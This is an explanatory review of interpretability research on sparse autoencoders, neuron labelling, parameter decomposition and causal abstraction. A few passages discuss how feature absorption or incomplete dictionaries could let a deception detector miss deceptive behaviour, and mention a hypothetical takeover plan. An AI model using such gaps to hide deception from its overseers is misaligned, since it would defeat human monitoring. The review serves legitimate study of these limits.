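Dictionaries agree more when they are trained on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens strictly matched only 2% of the reference's entries, and one trained on 50 million matched 29%, although both reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that the entries have settled. Even much more data may not settle them all, since about 8% of entries in the GPT-2 experiment were still unstable after 10 billion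 tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries converge as training data grows, under certain conditions. One condition is identifiability, which means that only one set of entries, apart from reordering, minimises the training objective. The four-dimensional example shows how that condition could fail.

The stability of the entries also depends on the SAE's design. Most of these results come from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of active entries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3% of entries were unstable in SAEs with the older sparsity penalty, but these SAEs explained about 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with a similar number of active entries. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritize consistency, and report an average correlation of 0.80 between matched entries of TopK SAEs after suitable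 design choices. Substantial instability could remain, because the average would also be 0.80 if three-quarters of the entries matched perfectly and the rest had a correlation of 0.2.

The instability seems serious for rare and narrow entries and modest for those that contribute most. But comparing runs can't reveal a bias they all share. If the training objective rewards the wrong components, runs with different seeds may all produce the same wrong ones.

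### Entries that combine several features

The sparsity penalty is one source of such a bias. Suppose that a model represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and shape, and rebuild "blue square" from two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine entries, one for each combination. If the blue and square directions are perpendicular and both have strength 1, the smaller dictionary's penalty is 2, the sum of the two strengths. The larger dictionary can use a single entry that points halfway between them, with a strength of 1.41. Its penalty is therefore lower, even if the model represents colour and shape independently.

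In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the entries in real SAE dictionaries are canonical, meaning that the set is unique, complete and atomic (no entry divides into smaller ones). They first took entries from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 and inserted them one at a time into a dictionary of 768. If the reconstruction improved, the entry had supplied something the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the entry had duplicated something that the SAE was now adding twice. The 657 entries with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

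The remaining entries represented the same information as earlier entries in a different form. Some were narrower versions of a single earlier entry, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Others resembled several earlier entries at once, as an entry for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the entries of the first to split such composites into parts. They trained it to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in a large GPT-2 dictionary from about four of its own 2,304 directions. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and an entry for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the labels of the parts, it picked the right original entry from five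 options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

This is good evidence that many entries are not atomic, but weaker evidence about the model, because the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it was rebuilding. The Einstein entry may contain something specific to Einstein that no combination of general entries supplies. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task.

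### Absorption

A composite of colour and shape requires extra dictionary entries, but when one feature implies another, an SAE can activate fewer entries without enlarging the dictionary. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so an SAE with an entry for each feature could activate both whenever the word appears. It could instead add the "starts with S" direction to the entry for "short" and leave the "starts with S" entry inactive on that word. The reconstruction stays perfect with one active entry instead of two. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

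They found this case in Gemma-2-2B. They asked the model for the first letter of a word, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the letter from the model's activations. One entry in a public SAE seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often it was right when active with what share of S-words it caught, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the probe could read the S.

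An entry for "short" was active instead. It pointed only about a fifth as far in the "starts with S" direction as the general entry did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of the entry's direction and repeated the test, switching the entry off had no significant effect. So the model had and used the information, but the dictionary represented it as part of the entry for "short".

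The cause of absorption is easiest to see with artificial data. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four entries on activations made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When they changed the data so that a specific feature appeared only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one without affecting the other two. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

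Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts it, since it includes only cases where the general entry is completely inactive and one specific entry dominates. This is a serious problem for anyone using an entry as an alarm, because an entry for deception might be active on every example a researcher inspects but inactive on a kind of deception that has its own entry.

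### What a good label proves

Researchers can't read millions of entries by hand, so they have another language model write the labels. They give it passages in which an entry is active, and it describes what the passages have in common. To score the label, they have a model make predictions from it. In simulation scoring, the model predicts how active the entry will be on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. Detection scoring takes less compute because the model only has to pick out the passages in which the entry is active. In fuzzing, the model is given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether these are the tokens that activate the entry.

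A high score shows that the label describes the entry, but not that the model learned anything corresponding to it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions were copies saved before training began. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they also ran a trained model on inputs in which a word received a new random vector every time it appeared.

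The study scored 100 entries from each SAE by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained weights scored higher. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random weights.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the text itself may explain part of this. Even in an untrained model, "Tuesday" starts with the same vector every time, and random layers may preserve enough of the difference between that vector and others for an SAE to find it. An entry labelled "the word Tuesday" would then be accurate even though the model had learned nothing. They also suggest that random layers may add sparse structure of their own, and they leave the cause open.

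They say that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but that the usual scores can't show which. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues found another difference when they repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The labels could still score highly, but few entries recurred from one seed to the next. Checking stability across seeds can therefore expose a failure that label scores miss.

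Labels also depend on which activations the labelling model is shown, usually the strongest. Suppose an entry detects chess, which appears in 1 token out of 1,000 with strength 10. The entry's direction has a cosine of 0.2 with an unrelated feature for recipes, which appears in 20 tokens out of 1,000, also with strength 10. The entry's activation is then 10 on chess and 2 on recipes. The strongest examples are all about chess, so the label is too, but 20 of every 21 activations come from recipes. The label would score perfectly on a test that used only strong activations, so finding the problem requires sampling from all of them.

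Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label based on selected examples as weak evidence. They give more weight to a label that predicts activations on unseen text, and more still to one that holds up against counterexamples and distinguishes an entry from its close neighbours. In the first-letter experiments, very sparse SAEs tended to miss many words with the right letter, while less sparse ones missed fewer but also activated on words with the wrong letter.

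### What interventions add

Even if a label accurately describes when an entry is active, we may learn little from it about what the entry does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two transcoder entries that both seem to mean "green". The examples that activate them most strongly are similar, and both are active when Claude answers a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other changes nothing.

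The researchers explained the difference by looking at which later entries each one influences. The entry that mattered influences entries for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other influences entries for hexadecimal colour codes, the numbers that web designers use. To test this, the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited the second entry. The answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

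This is more impressive than finding an entry that changes an answer, because the researchers predicted in advance where an apparently useless entry would matter. Such predictions are still hard to make routinely. The researchers collected ten deliberately difficult groups of three to five entries that looked alike and asked Claude Opus 4.7 which one in each group would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 from the strongest examples alone, barely better than chance. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the output words that each entry promotes and the entry's later connections.

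*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends three checks on an entry. Switching the entry off should remove its concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the corresponding behaviour, and the effects should not spread to other concepts. An entry that fails the first check may still be relevant, since other entries may carry the same concept.

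Passing such checks doesn't prove that the model normally uses the entry, either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues (2024), which a model with two internal numbers can illustrate. The first number is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but nothing reads it. The second controls the output and is normally 0 for both animals. Now take the direction halfway between the two, (0.71, 0.71). The cat activation (1, 0) has a component of 0.71 along it, and the dog activation (−1, 0) has a component of −0.71. If a researcher gives the cat activation the dog's component, it becomes

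(1, 0) − 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, −1)

The output changes because the second number has changed. The intervention has opened a route that the model never otherwise uses, which makes it look as if the model uses this direction to tell cats from dogs. Swaps like the one from Texas to California in the first section are harder to explain this way, because the new output was the specific one that the hypothesis predicted. Such an accident is even less likely when predictions succeed on several different prompts.

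None of this requires the dictionary to be unique. Inhibiting one entry changed "Green" to "Red", and that result holds even if another seed would have produced different entries. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations instead of a list of the features the model uses, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives similar advice. I think a useful division is enough for many purposes, but not for claims about everything in a model, such as the claim that it has no feature for deceiving its users. If another run could add thousands of readable entries, the absence of an entry from one dictionary is very weak evidence that the model lacks that feature.

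### Dividing the weights instead

SAEs and transcoders work on activations. Parameter decomposition, which researchers introduced in 2025, divides the weights that produce them. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece measures how much of its input lies along the direction v and outputs that amount along the direction u. Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, so the pieces and Δ always add up to exactly the model's own weights, whereas a transcoder only approximates a layer.

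The sum alone doesn't pick out the right pieces, because a matrix has infinitely many such decompositions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) also require that only a few pieces be needed on any input. A small network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. Training then removes the unnecessary pieces, wholly or partly, and penalises any change in the model's predictions. Some of the combinations removed are random, and an optimiser chooses others to change the predictions as much as possible.

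The model's output has to stay the same when any combination of unnecessary pieces is removed, because this rules out invented pieces. Suppose the original weight is 1, so it copies its input. A decomposition could split it into a weight of 1 for animals and another for tools, with Δ = −1 so that the three sum to 1. On a sentence about animals, keeping only the animal piece gives the right output. But the tool piece is supposedly irrelevant there, so keeping it as well should make no difference. If it is kept and Δ is removed, the output is twice what it should be, and training penalises the split.

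In practice, the method avoided feature splitting. The researchers, half of them at the company Goodfire, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. When they varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the standard amount, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of dictionary entries in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

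Their main decomposition had 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were in use overall and about 205 were needed at any one token. It also covered attention, which attribution graphs treat as fixed. In the second attention layer, one piece responds to forms of "to be" and another to the word "it", and together they direct attention from the verb back to "it". The attention score is a sum over pairs of pieces. That layer has 15 pieces on one side and 48 on the other, so there are only 720 pairs to examine. Most of these pieces were spread over several attention heads, so a study of single heads would have missed them. As a proof of concept, the researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

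The pieces did not fully account for even this small model. With every piece switched on and only Δ removed, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. Randomly removing the unnecessary pieces lowered that figure to 27%, and keeping only the necessary ones lowered it to between 8% and 12%. The decomposition tolerated about 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations, but after 160 steps its predictions bore little relation to the original's. Weak activations were also a problem here. Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts on which a piece was needed, plus one intruder, and asked it to spot the intruder. Its scores rose sharply when they ignored cases in which the estimated need was below 0.1.

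Larger models have been harder. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied Goodfire's method to one weight matrix in Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) and one in Qwen-3-8B (about 8 billion). The pieces scored 0.20 and 0.22 on a similar intruder test, where guessing scores 0.20. The paper's own method scored 0.62 and 0.57. It links each piece to an entry in a sparse dictionary of activations and uses the piece only when that entry is active. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the model.

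To test the pieces, Cao and colleagues deleted those that most affected a chosen feature and measured how much that feature changed relative to others. In Qwen, these deletions were 6.7 times as targeted as deletions of random pieces, while deletions based on Goodfire's method were no better than random. They also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million parameters, into 442,368 pieces. Some of these matched parts of a circuit that earlier researchers had found by other means.

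By late 2026, parameter decomposition covered whole models about the size of GPT-2 small and single matrices in models with billions of parameters. The version that works in the larger models lacks part of the approach's appeal, its protection against splitting. That protection came from requiring the model to still work after any combination of unnecessary pieces was removed. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement because it brought mixed or worse results in their tests. Their pieces also depend on a sparse dictionary to determine when they are active, so an entry that is wrongly inactive on "short" would switch off its piece of the weights as well.

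## Can single neurons be read after all?

The tools in the last section all replace the neuron with some other unit, because neurons seemed too mixed to study directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in modern language models by studying them directly. He also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the famous mixed neurons that put researchers off. Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

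Some OpenAI employees treated the essay as a historic event. Interpretability researchers reacted more calmly, and the blogger thezvi's reaction, in *I Can See Everything*, was between the two.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known mixed neuron is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had seen the images that activate it hundreds of times before he asked what they might all have in common. He decided almost at once that it was a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a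 dobermann's.

The pool table is better evidence for the "V shape" label than the cats and cars are, because the label "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect the neuron to respond to a pool table. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This matters to anyone who relies on the new label, because "V shape" is correct but incomplete if the neuron responds more strongly to a cat's face than to a bare V.

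*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" across unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the structure they described.

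Cammarata's retraining experiments are stronger evidence. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with architectural changes since introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret in the retrained network. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, a network of the same size should have had the same problem. The result counts against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's late layers, but it is weaker evidence about language models, which have far more to represent.

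Even when individual neurons are readable, they can also miss some features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on the network's early layers found curve detectors that were not apparent in individual neurons and that filled gaps in the known set. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata blames some apparent polysemanticity on poor tools, poor explanations and networks that learned badly. He attributes most of the rest to recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The full phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily call its meanings unrelated.

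Superposition and recursive generalisation lead to different predictions about which meanings share a neuron. Under superposition, features can share a neuron simply because they rarely occur together. Many other arrangements would have worked almost as well, so nobody should be able to guess a neuron's other meanings from knowing one. Under recursive generalisation, each new meaning should resemble an earlier one.

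If a network is short of neurons, superposition predicts more neurons that mix unrelated concepts, while recursive generalisation predicts neurons that represent broader concepts. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found broader concepts in the small ones. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one has neurons for particular kinds of car.

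Resemblance is a loose standard, though, because a long enough chain of plausible steps could connect "iy" to nearly anything. The order in which the neuron's responses appear is harder to fit after the fact. It should start responding to "iy" first, then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Researchers can test this with checkpoints from training, and Cammarata says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked.

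Even if the chain is genuine, switching off this neuron to stop a model from discussing home repairs might also change how it handles names such as Riyadh.

### What the audits counted

In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. By the project's most generous measure, 5,203 neurons (about 1.7%) were interpretable, meaning that the explanation captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activations. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, is that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

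A neuron pole is the positive or the negative end of a neuron's activity. A ReLU neuron has only a positive end, because its activation is never negative. Many newer language models use a design called SwiGLU, in which a neuron multiplies two numbers:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP layer, g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. When the first factor is large and positive, the activation a has the same sign as the second. The neuron then adds a fixed vector w, multiplied by a, to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations therefore change the stream in opposite directions and can have different functions.

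Counting poles instead of neurons raises the score, because a neuron with two functions, one at each pole, counts as two poles with one function each. If 90% of poles passed the test independently of one another, both poles would pass in only 81% of neurons.

The criterion changed between the 1.7% and 70% figures. Both concern the same model, so the rise can't be due to newer models having cleaner neurons. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weak activations include other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Suppose such a neuron responds to the Titanic with strength 10 on one token in 10,000, and to looser associations with strength 0.5 on one token in ten. By the variance formula p(1 − p)s², where p is frequency and s is strength, the Titanic contributes about 0.01 and the associations 0.0225. The label "the Titanic" then accounts for only about 31% of the variance,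 too little to pass a test that requires half. An auditor who looked mainly at strong activations would still conclude that the neuron responds mainly to the Titanic.

In a frontier model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to Bengali text and to URLs in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random letters and digits. He expected this one to be an arbitrary mixture, but decoding the URLs and translating the Bengali revealed "pr" again. Tools can also make a neuron's activations look unrelated when they aren't. One tool assessed the Titanic neuron using only the preceding text, which hid the fact that some of its "unrelated" activations came just before the word "boat".

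The 70% and 90% figures come from different models and count different units. thezvi concludes that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata warns that his figure depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what one counts as a single thing, and he doesn't think that settling on one score is very important. He kept a number in the essay because early readers felt lost without one.

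Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's criterion for a single meaning is too loose. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The dispute is partly about what to count. Cammarata says that about 97% of neurons in the sets he has examined most closely are not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. The "iy" neuron is not an arbitrary mixture either, but a critic could reasonably say it has three meanings.

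The closest thing to an independent check is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examines what neurons write instead of what activates them. It describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in two otherwise dissimilar questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view that unrelated mixtures are rare, but it doesn't replicate his 90% figure, which counts poles rather than the concepts a neuron writes at one moment.

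### Labels, complete labels and explanations

Someone who says neurons are readable may mean that people can label them, that the labels are complete, or that the labels together explain what the model computes.

There is now good evidence that people can label many neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model given a description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also made it possible to write new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus, which would be hard to do with a wrong description.

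Good labels do not prove that neurons are special, since dictionary entries from random networks can have them too. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, used a test that needs no labels. They matched each unit of one model to the single coordinate of another model's hidden states that correlated best with it, and measured the correlation on new sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating those hidden states, which preserves every distance between them but mixes the coordinates. If a model's own coordinates were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference.

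The rotation lowered the average correlation only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it did so in all 12 pairs of models. The match with recordings of people's brains as they read the same sentences also fell, by about 17% in one experiment and 27% in another. But the best rotation that de Varda and colleagues could find did better than the original coordinates, so they call the original coordinates partially canonical. Their test used hidden states, not MLP neurons, so it is indirect evidence for Cammarata's claim.

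*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares neurons more directly with transcoder features, their main alternative. Many transcoder features were close copies of single MLP neurons, and the most active neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features. The features that did not copy a neuron varied from one random seed to another, but they included many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represented, so someone who read only neurons would miss them.

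It is much less certain whether the labels are complete. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the mixture-of-experts neurons' activations on each pass through the model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This gives some reason to ignore weak activations, except perhaps on rare inputs, which barely affect the average loss. When they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, they undid 73% of the damage that a simulation could have undone. They also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

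The 95% accuracy is less impressive for a neuron that is rarely active. Suppose a neuron responds in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron responds. The judge would correctly pick out 95 passages and wrongly pick out 495 others, so about five in six of its picks would be wrong. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

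The texts used to study a neuron also limit what a label can cover. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. The texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in the corpus show that a description can hold beyond the data behind it. They also show that 10 billion tokens did not include the input that activates the neuron most strongly.

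Even complete labels would not explain the model, because its behaviour also depends on how neurons combine. Hindustan Times illustrates Nanda's worry about this with a neuron for pointed objects that might contribute to a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. The neurons in GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, and nobody knows in advance which pairs matter.

Facts are a milder example. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons before a model answered a factual question incorrectly. Most of these neurons were recognisably related to the fact, so their individual contributions are readable, but the answer depends on their combined effect. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) therefore classifies groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by their effect on the next token. Some groups complete a fixed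 phrase such as "on behalf of". Others make an ordinary word less likely even though it would have suited the topic, and a label based only on the texts that activate them could easily miss this.

The harshest critics have this gap in mind, or something close to it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of the best models' internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%. He also objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure doesn't contradict the 90%, because most neurons could have a recognisable main role while almost all of the computation that connects them remained unexplained. *Media Monitor* quotes no calculation behind the 0.01%, and there is no agreed way to measure such a share, so the figure is best treated as a rough judgement.

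Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. The companion paper came out later, and its experiments partly address the first complaint. The second still stands, although Tigges and colleagues have begun to trace which components drive a neuron and which use its output.

Cammarata argues that each neuron researchers explain should narrow the possible explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword, so explaining a whole network may be easier than finding only the parts that matter for something like deception. In the most ambitious version of this idea, which he calls highly speculative, reading a network's own mechanisms would be most of what interpretability needs. He has also said that some people took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

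## Can several mechanisms fit the same behaviour?

Labels for single neurons leave open what the neurons compute together, and more than one answer may fit the evidence. The logical function XOR is small enough to show why. It takes two inputs, a and b, each of them 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two logic circuits that compute it:

Either but not both: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

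One without the other: (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | Either but not both | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | One without the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four rows cover every possible input, and the two circuits give the same output for each, so no one can tell which circuit a device uses from its inputs and outputs alone. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence, ignoring trivial differences such as swapping the labels 0 and 1. The mechanism behind XOR is not identifiable from input-output data.

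The intermediate columns do differ, so looking inside ought to help. Take a small network that computes XOR in three steps:

v = ReLU(a + b − 1)

u = ReLU(2a + 2b − 3v)

y = u − v

The network's answer is 1 if y is above 1.5, and 0 otherwise. On the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, v takes the values 0, 0, 0, 1, so it computes AND. On the same inputs, u takes the values 0, 2, 2, 1. If a researcher counts any positive value as "on", u computes OR, and the network seems to use "either but not both". If only values above 1.5 count, u already computes XOR. Both readings fit every activation on every input.

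An intervention can distinguish them. Suppose we run the network on 10 but set u to 1, its value on 11. OR is 1 for both inputs, so if u represented OR, the answer should stay at 1. Instead, y falls from 2 to 1 and the answer becomes 0, as the XOR reading predicts.

### Counting the explanations

Interventions do not always settle the question. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then listed possible explanations of how it did so. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, as with u above, and found 45,543 consistent readings in all, or about 536 per circuit.

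The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that could hold its intermediate steps. This test was stricter because swapping activations between inputs had to change the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, but both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations. But the two algorithms that passed the swap test are competing explanations of the same network. This differs from the case of modular addition (addition that wraps round like a clock), where separately trained networks have learned different algorithms.

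When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. A language model computes far more than XOR, so these toy counts shouldn't be extrapolated to models like Claude.

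Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they have found different circuits for the same behaviour there too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that varying the input text led to structurally different circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Those circuits were functionally interchangeable, so the differences are fairly harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. This is more worrying because the explanation then depends partly on who did the analysis.

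*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of groups of neurons like those reported in demonstrations. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Published examples tend to be clear-cut, so they may be the cases where the explanation is closest to unique.

### Causal abstraction

The swap that ruled out OR is a small example of causal abstraction, a theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is 1 if both pairs match or both are mismatched. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches,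 B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the output is 1 if B₁ = B₂. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers proceed as follows.

1. They choose a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, which determines what part of a layer's activation stands for B₁.
2. They run the network on a base input, such as KK MM. Both pairs match, so the output should be 1.
3. They run it on a source input, such as KT MM, and record the part that stands for B₁.
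4. They run the base input again with the recorded part in place of the original. In the algorithm, B₁ is now 0 and B₂ is still 1, so the output should change to 0.
5. They repeat this for many pairs of inputs and for each variable. The share of cases in which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's is called interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on this task in which no grouping of individual neurons passed the test. The algorithm did fit when the researchers rotated a layer's coordinates, so that each variable could be spread over many neurons. Researchers usually find such a rotation with distributed alignment search, which adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the swaps have the predicted effect. Because that same effect is then used as evidence that the search succeeded, it is important to limit what the search can do.

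### A flexible map can fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed the limit and allowed any reversible map. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network perfectly, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses any information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
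- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map can compute the algorithm itself. If an activation preserves the whole input, the map can compute B₁ from it, whether or not the network ever compares the first pair. After a swap, the map can convert the altered variables back into an activation that leads to the algorithm's answer. The network only has to preserve the input and be able to produce each output.

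Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. The maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task and are therefore not covered by the theorem. Rotations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the proposed algorithm, unless one knows how flexible the map was.

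### When swapping or removing a part misleads

A single direction can also mislead. In the cat-and-dog example, the swap opened a route that the model never otherwise uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this a dormant pathway and reports one in GPT-2 small.

The task was again to complete a sentence with the right name. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for that name, with 100% meaning that the preference disappeared. Swapping the whole activation of one MLP layer gave −8%, so the preference grew slightly. But swapping only along a single direction that they had found in the same layer with distributed alignment search gave 46.7%.

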